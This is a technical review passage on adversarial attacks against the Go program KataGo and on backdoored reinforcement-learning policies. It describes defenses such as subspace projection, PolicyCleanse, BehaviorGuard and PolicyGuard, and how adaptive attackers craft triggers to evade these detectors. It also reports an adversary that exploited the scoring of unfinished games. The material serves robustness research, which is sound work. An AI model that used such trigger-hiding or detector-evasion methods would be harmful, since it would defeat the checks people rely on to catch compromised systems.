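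In the gift attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones for nothing, apparently expecting to capture one in return. That recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and the exchange revives one of the adversary's dead groups. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. A human player would not offer the stones, and more practice with rings would not have fixed KataGo's mistake.

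### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Training on known positions can only cover attacks that someone has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a defense that searches for new attacks during training. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained that adversary against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its general skill.

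At 256 visits, each victim soon learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games. The final victim also beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them.

These results show little about how the victim would fare against new attacks. Tseng and colleagues also tested the final victim against adversaries not used in the nine rounds. One, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It builds a long ring and leaves many of its own stones open to capture. The victim could save itself by capturing almost any of them, but it connects two parts of the ring instead and loses the whole group. Another new adversary, which begins by passing several times, won 91% of games at the same number of visits.

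The victim had not trained against the ninth-round adversary either, because no defense round followed. This adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

All these attacks still use rings, which differ in location, size and what the adversary builds inside them. A human who knows how to beat one of the attacks can beat them all, but the victim seems to learn each variant separately. Rings are rare in ordinary self-play and come in a huge number of forms, so a few adversaries, each of which tends to build one shape, may not provide enough variety for the victim to learn the general rule.

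A tester who stopped at certain rounds could have mistaken the adversary's failure for a successful defense. The round-eight adversary trained for 308 GPU-days but did poorly when its victim used 16 or more visits. The round-nine adversary beat the same victim even at high visits, so an effective attack existed that the round-eight adversary had not found.

The defense also weakened KataGo in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim.

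### Would a different network help?

Until recently, KataGo and most other strong Go programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighboring points layer by layer. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, a web post about human victories over Go programs, was more than 70% confident that convolutional networks and a shortage of suitable training data together explain the failure.

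Tseng and colleagues tested the first half of this explanation by training a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into patches and lets every patch exchange information directly with every other. With 32,768 visits, the transformer played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had not trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

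The weakness therefore does not depend on convolution, although a deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that only plays opponents with the same tendencies may never encounter the positions that would correct its mistakes.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and is trained on a million human games. On 24 recorded games by the original adversary, its "attack probability", as the paper calls it, was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network trained on the same games. The mixed network evidently evaluates these rings better. But the recorded attacks were not designed for it, so this is an oblivious test. The original adversary had also looked nearly harmless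 against the vision transformer before Tseng and colleagues trained it further.

According to its update log, KataGo has since adopted transformers, releasing the first official version that supports them in July 2026 and moving its self-play to them from late August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. But the project rates its networks by having them play each other, and such games could easily fail to reveal a weakness that all of them share. Nobody seems to have published results for an adversary trained against the 2026 transformers.

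### More search, fewer losses

The next table shows how often each adversary won as the victim searched more. Every adversary used 600 visits per move. The compute column gives the adversary's total training compute, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the victim's. A dash marks a combination not among the main published results.

| Victim | Adversary | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
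|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defense | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Final victim of nine rounds | Round nine | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Final victim of nine rounds | New, long ring | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
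| Final victim of nine rounds | New, passes first | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, trained further | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The attackers broke both kinds of adversarial training at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues estimate KataGo is already superhuman. The attacks were only partly successful at higher visit counts. The undefended network still lost 72% of its games when Wang and colleagues gave it ten million visits, while the May 2024 network lost 56% at 65,536 visits. The two new adversaries that did well against the final victim at 512 visits almost never won at 4,096.

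Some of this improvement would have occurred without any defense, because more search strengthens any Go program. Tseng and colleagues therefore compared each curve with a baseline in which the victim plays a copy of itself that has a fixed amount of search. If extra search corrected the flaw efficiently, the victim would need no more of it to beat the adversary than to beat its copy. But the victim needed more search to beat the strongest cyclic adversaries, which are otherwise weak players, than to beat its copy. Extra search was much more effective against the gift attack and the new adversary with the long ring.

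Defending with search also takes a lot of compute. The May 2024 network still lost more than half of its games with a budget of 65,536 visits, which is 1,024 times the threshold for superhuman play.

### What an attack costs

A budget of half a meter or of 8 brightness levels has no counterpart in Go, where the adversary may make any legal move. A perfect player would beat KataGo too, without showing that anything is wrong with it. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness partly by the compute needed to train a successful adversary. Written as a formula, their definition is

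$$C_p(\pi)=\min_{\alpha}\big\{c(\alpha):\;P(\alpha\text{ beats }\pi)\ge 1-p\big\}$$

where $\pi$ is the victim, $c(\alpha)$ is the compute used to train adversary $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ may use no more compute per move than the victim. With $p=0.1$, for example, the adversary has to win 90% of its games.

Nobody can search all possible training methods, so each successful attack gives only an upper bound on the training an attacker needs. Repeating the victim's entire training gives a trivial bound, because it produces a player of equal strength, which wins half of the games. An attack that wins 50% of games is therefore informative only if it uses much less training than the victim did. The training needed also depends on what the attacker can access, since an attacker who can copy the victim's weights reaches 50% without any training.

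The choice of denominator can change the result greatly. The 8% figure for the attack on practiced positions seems to come from dividing 1,448 GPU-days of additional attacker training by the 18,412 GPU-days that KataGo trained after the defense began. But almost all of KataGo's training in that period was ordinary self-play. If games from attack positions accounted for 0.3% of it, the defense itself used about 55 GPU-days, and the attack used about 26 times as much.

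The new adversary with the long ring took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the 28,296 used to build the final victim. Of those 28,296, 21,681 went into the original KataGo network before anyone defended it. Training the victims and adversaries in the nine defense rounds took about 4,390 GPU-days, so the attack took 32% as much compute as adding the defense.

For the vision transformer, the ratio is above 100% because the victim trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the adversary trained for 2,632, of which 409 were specific to this victim. This result shows that transformers also have the weakness, but not that finding it took little compute.

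The adversary with the long ring won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the undefended network. Nine rounds of defense had therefore not increased the compute needed to find an attack at low search. They had increased it at high search. This adversary stopped improving with a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, whereas the original one had progressed rapidly from low to high search.

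Training compute measures how hard an attack is to discover, but using a known attack can be much easier. A human expert reproduced several of the new attacks by hand, including a cyclic attack on the vision transformer. Once someone has published the games, the next attacker may be able to learn the attack from them with some practice and no training compute.

The defender also needed more compute to find attacks than to learn to stop them. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days it took to train the victims. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, and training against a population of different strategies instead of copies of one player. They also propose updating the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, which would remove the frozen target that victim-play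 relies on.

### Training attackers for a fair test

The starting point of an attacker's training affects which attacks it finds. Tseng and colleagues began some runs from the finished cyclic adversary and others from a checkpoint saved after 164 GPU-days of its training. At that stage, the adversary did not yet build rings and could beat KataGo only when KataGo was limited to one visit per move. One of the runs from this early checkpoint found the gift attack, which a tester who only refined the known cyclic attack would probably have missed.

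Late starting points seem to help adversaries win at high search. The adversaries that still won at 65,536 visits had all started from one that could already beat a strong KataGo with plenty of search, while both adversaries from the early checkpoint failed at high search. However, the adversary that begins by passing also failed, despite its late start. A thorough test needs both early and late starts, because early checkpoints add variety. In one run, an adversary that started with the weights of the undefended KataGo network made no progress against that network in 50 million training steps.

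The victim in training should also match the victim in the final test. During training, KataGo normally turns off one of its rules for choosing moves to speed up learning, but it uses the rule in real games. Some adversaries therefore trained against a weaker opponent than the one they later faced, and their win rates dropped in evaluation. Tseng and colleagues switched the rule back on and matched other settings as well.

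An attacker may also learn to exploit the training setup. While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was prolonging games until they reached the move limit. The program then scored the unfinished board, which could give the adversary a win in a position it would have lost if play had continued. At one point 59% of games ended this way. Counting them as losses reduced the share to 22%, and a harsher penalty reduced it to zero. Without these changes, training might have produced an adversary that could win only through the scoring of unfinished games.

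An attacker that has stopped improving may still be far from the best attack. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against victims using a lot of search. The two new Go adversaries won only 4% and 5% of their games at 4,096 visits, but the round-nine adversary won 59% against the same victim with the same amount of search. As in the robot tests by Andam and colleagues, the failure of a few attackers is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

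## Defenses against policies with hidden triggers

Unlike the attackers discussed so far, a backdoor attacker trains the policy or tampers with its training before the victim starts using it. The backdoored policy behaves normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its observations, and then it acts to further the attacker's aim. Many users can't afford to train a good policy, so they may download one from a party they have no reason to trust.

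Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driving policy that works well until someone places a special sticker in the camera's view. In their model, the attacker publishes a policy $\pi^\dagger$ and keeps a trigger function $f$ secret. At step $t$ the policy receives

$$\hat{s}_t=s_t+f(s_0,\dots,s_t)$$

in place of the true state $s_t$, as in any observation attack. On every state that occurs in normal use, $\pi^\dagger$ acts exactly like an optimal policy, so a test drive reveals nothing.

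A single triggered step can greatly reduce an agent's return. Bharti and colleagues construct a small problem in which one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while the other gives nothing immediately and 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second action has a return of 99. A trigger that makes the agent take the first action therefore reduces its return by 98, even if the attacker never interferes again.

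An attacker who knows which defense the user will apply can design both the policy and the trigger to evade it. An adaptive test must therefore let the attacker retrain the policy to evade the defense, which is a stronger test than only trying new triggers on an existing policy.

### Keeping only the directions of clean data

Bharti and colleagues leave the policy's weights alone and filter what it sees. The defender first runs the policy in a trusted environment without triggers and records its observations. From these, the defender computes the covariance matrix, whose eigenvectors $u_i$ are the directions in which clean observations vary and whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how much they vary. The filter keeps the $d$ directions with the largest eigenvalues:

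$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_iu_i^{\top},\qquad a_t\sim\pi^\dagger(P\hat{s}_t)$$

Suppose the car has a third input besides speed and distance, a diagnostic channel that is always zero in normal driving. Clean observations never vary along that channel, so the projection sets it to zero, and a trigger hidden there never reaches the policy.

The proof assumes that every trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. Then $Pf=0$, and the policy receives the same input with the trigger as without it. For rewards between 0 and 1 and enough clean samples, the filtered policy's value $V$ under attack satisfies, with high probability,

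$$V^*-V\;\le\;\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i}\;+\;\varepsilon$$

where $V^*$ is the optimal value without an attack, $L$ limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with its input, and $\varepsilon$ is the error from estimating the directions. The square root measures the normal variation that the filter throws away.

In experiments on two Atari games, Boxing and Breakout, the filtered policies recovered their normal scores. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because it requires far more data than the experiments used. A Breakout observation has 28,224 numbers, and the filter kept about 20,000 directions. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 1 and every other constant set to 1, the formula gives a requirement of about $6\times10^{16}$ samples, while Bharti and colleagues used tens of thousands. They also tested only triggers that suited the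 filter. In Boxing, for instance, the trigger occupied a byte of the game's memory that is always zero in normal play.

### A trigger that resembles the game

The subspace spanned by clean data includes many states that never appear in the data. If speed and distance to the vehicle ahead both vary in normal driving, the projection keeps every combination of the two, even full speed one meter behind a truck. A trigger that appears nowhere in the clean data can therefore pass through the projection unchanged.

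Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, used this gap to defeat the defense on Breakout. Their trigger looked like ordinary game content, but the game's rules never produce it. The trigger survived the projection, and the policy's score did not recover no matter how many clean samples they used. Changing the number of directions also had little effect. The same filter still removed a simple square in the corner of the screen. The attack was adaptive because Vyas and colleagues identified an assumption behind the defense and chose a trigger that violated it, though they did not optimize the trigger against the filter.

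The theorem is still true. It bounds the loss when the trigger lies in the discarded directions, and the new trigger does not, so the bound does not apply. Similarly, a smoothed agent's certificate remains true when an attacker exceeds the budget it covers. Refuting the theorem would require a trigger that satisfies every assumption and still causes a loss above the bound.

The place where the proof uses the assumption also shows what happens without it. Since $P(s+f)=Ps+Pf$, any part of the trigger inside the kept directions reaches the policy. Repeating the other steps of the proof adds at most

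$$\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max\|Pf\|_2$$

to the loss. A trigger that leaks through only slightly may do little harm, but one that lies entirely within the kept directions arrives at full strength.

Nothing forces the attacker to respect this assumption, because the attacker chooses the trigger, and the defender can't check whether a secret trigger satisfies it. Bharti and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation of their defense. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies a similar filter to programs that control mobile networks, still relies on it. Its full recovery from as few as eight clean states is therefore not evidence that it would work against triggers like the one in Breakout.

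Vyas and colleagues propose monitoring the activity of the policy's neurons instead. Their detector learns each neuron's normal range from clean episodes and raises an alarm if too many neurons fall outside their ranges. In a grid world with lava, it caught 92% of triggered episodes at a false positive rate of 3%. This was the best result from nine detectors, each with 80 possible thresholds, so it probably overstates performance on new triggers. No attacker tried to evade the detector, even though whoever trains the policy also shapes its neurons' activity.

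### PolicyCleanse: searching for the trigger

In two-player games, the trigger can be a sequence of moves by the opponent. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) searches for such sequences before deployment. It freezes the suspect agent and trains an opponent against it, much as an attacker trains a learned adversary. The opponent acts for 10 steps against humanoid robots or 40 against four-legged "ants", then stands still for 50 steps while the method records the suspect agent's reward.

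The wait is necessary because a triggered agent takes several steps to fail. A humanoid that falls during this time counts as backdoored. Ants rarely fall, so the program compares an ant's total reward with the rewards from 500 runs against an idle opponent, and raises an alarm if it is about four standard deviations below the median.

PolicyCleanse correctly classified 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents of each type. A single search can easily miss a backdoor, and its success rate was as low as 11.6% for some ant agents, so PolicyCleanse repeats the search from many random starting conditions. If the searches were independent, 50 of them would all miss such a backdoor only about 0.2% of the time. The sequences they found often differed from the real trigger but still set off the failure. A trained network evidently responds to a range of similar moves, so a search can succeed without finding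 the exact trigger.

Guo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how PolicyCleanse works. The attacker makes the triggered agent fail more slowly, so that its reward during the 50-step wait looks normal. After each round of training, the attacker runs PolicyCleanse on the agent and adjusts how badly it may fail. After roughly 10 to 13 rounds, the agent escaped detection in all four games. But the attack lost more than 19.6% of its efficacy, and the agent took 14% to 59% more steps to fail.

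### What the attacker gave up

That loss is a benefit of the defense. Let $H(\pi)$ be the harm that the trigger does to agent $\pi$, and $D(\pi)$ the detector's score, with an alarm above $C$. An attacker who has to pass the test can achieve at most

$$\max_{\pi:\,D(\pi)\le C}H(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi}H(\pi)$$

The difference between the two sides is harm the user avoids even though the detector never raises an alarm. Suppose an agent loses 50 games in 100 without the trigger and 90 with it. If the attacker has to accept a fifth fewer losses, the agent loses 72, so the trigger causes 22 extra losses instead of 40. In three of the four real games, the triggered agent failed only about as often as an agent that saw no trigger. Slower failure also gives a human supervisor more time to intervene.

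The benefit is limited because a better attacker might lose less efficacy. Part of the loss seems to come from the agent's small recurrent network, which had trouble learning to fail slowly; a larger network might not. Guo and colleagues tested only one agent per game and acknowledge that more advanced attacks might evade PolicyCleanse without losing any efficacy. Their attack defeated PolicyCleanse as a detector, since passing the test no longer shows that an agent has no backdoor, but PolicyCleanse still limited the damage somewhat.

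### BehaviorGuard: no attacker who knew the defense

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, ignore the trigger and monitor the policy's actions while it runs. If the policy gives action $k$ the probability $p_{t,k}$ at step $t$, and this probability has mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in clean runs, the drift score is essentially

$$\text{BDS}_t=\frac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

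When the score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean scores for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing actions. Half the time, it substitutes the most typical action at that point in clean runs.

The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes, including a new test of the projection defense.

| Game | No trigger, no defense | No trigger, projection | Trigger, no defense | Trigger, projection | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
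|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1663 | 902 | 141 | 825 | 1656 |

The projection did much worse here than in the original experiments, even without a trigger, possibly in part because it had too little data. In their timing test, Yu and colleagues estimated the directions from ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps, fewer observations than Bharti and colleagues used for their main Breakout results.

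BehaviorGuard reports high scores, and its scores on Breakout are suspiciously high. The policy scored higher with both the trigger and the defense (518) than with the defense alone (465) or with neither (445). The defense's replacement actions may work well in part of the game, which would be less likely in an environment that varies more between episodes.

Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor inevitably shifts a policy's action probabilities, but their test is inconclusive because none of the attacks was optimized against the drift score. All the attacks came from earlier work or resembled it, and some hid the backdoor from defenses that look for unusual rewards. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who minimize drift to future work.

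The score also doesn't depend on the state. A car on an open road rarely brakes, so failing to brake behind a truck could produce an ordinary score. A policy that needs only one wrong action, as in the small problem by Bharti and colleagues, would take it before the five-step rule applies.

### PolicyGuard: an informed attacker and a refitted detector

Guo and Huang (2026) tested *PolicyGuard* against attackers who knew the defense. PolicyGuard fits a Gaussian process to the policy's clean episodes, after a recurrent network condenses each step and its history into a point. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a variance, or measure of uncertainty, for each prediction. Steps whose points lie far from the model's reference points usually receive a high variance. With a single reference point at distance $r$, measured in the model's unit of length, the variance is $1-e^{-r^2}$,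 which is 0 at the reference point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

Guo and Huang present a theorem that triggered steps have a higher expected variance than clean ones. It assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the reference points, which is exactly what an adaptive attacker would try to prevent. Unlike the projection theorem, this one has a flaw in its proof. With several reference points, the main part of the variance is

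$$1-k^{\top}K^{-1}k$$

where $k$ contains the step's similarities to the reference points and $K$ their similarities to one another. The proof claims that lowering every entry of $k$ must raise the variance, but this doesn't follow. Take two reference points 0.5 apart, a clean step at a distance of 0.95 from both, and a triggered step at distances of 1 and 1.5. The triggered step is farther from both points, yet its variance is 0.43 and the clean step's is 0.57. The assumption holds and the conclusion fails, so this example does refute the theorem as stated. The case for PolicyGuard therefore rests on its experiments.

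Those experiments measure AUROC, the probability that a random triggered step scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. PolicyGuard averaged about 0.86 across seven games. It did equally well when the attacker stored the harmful behavior as a separate policy that activates only under an exact condition. PolicyCleanse fell to 0.50 in that setting, probably because moves that only resemble the trigger have no effect there. In a test against a recent attack on Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps but also flagged 10% of clean ones, or about 100 in a clean episode of 1,000 steps.

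The first informed attacker, in two games between humanoids, adjusted the harmful actions until the Gaussian process rated them as normal, then trained the agent to perform them after the trigger. The agent did not learn the backdoor when 40% or less of the training data was poisoned. With more poisoned data, the trigger began to work, but the agent played noticeably worse without it, and its triggered steps looked suspicious again. The second attacker, on Breakout, optimized the trigger's appearance to minimize the model's variance and then trained a policy with it. PolicyGuard's AUROC was 0.837 against this attack, compared with 0.869 against the ordinary one.

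In both tests, Guo and Huang refitted the Gaussian process after the attack, which is realistic because a user would fit the detector to the policy they had downloaded. But the attackers optimized against a single earlier copy, and Guo and Huang think the Breakout trigger was overfitted to it. An attacker could fit many copies in advance and optimize the average result, as EOT does for random noise, or penalize high variance while training the policy. PolicyGuard withstood the attacks it faced, but its robustness to an informed attacker remains uncertain until someone tries these stronger ones.
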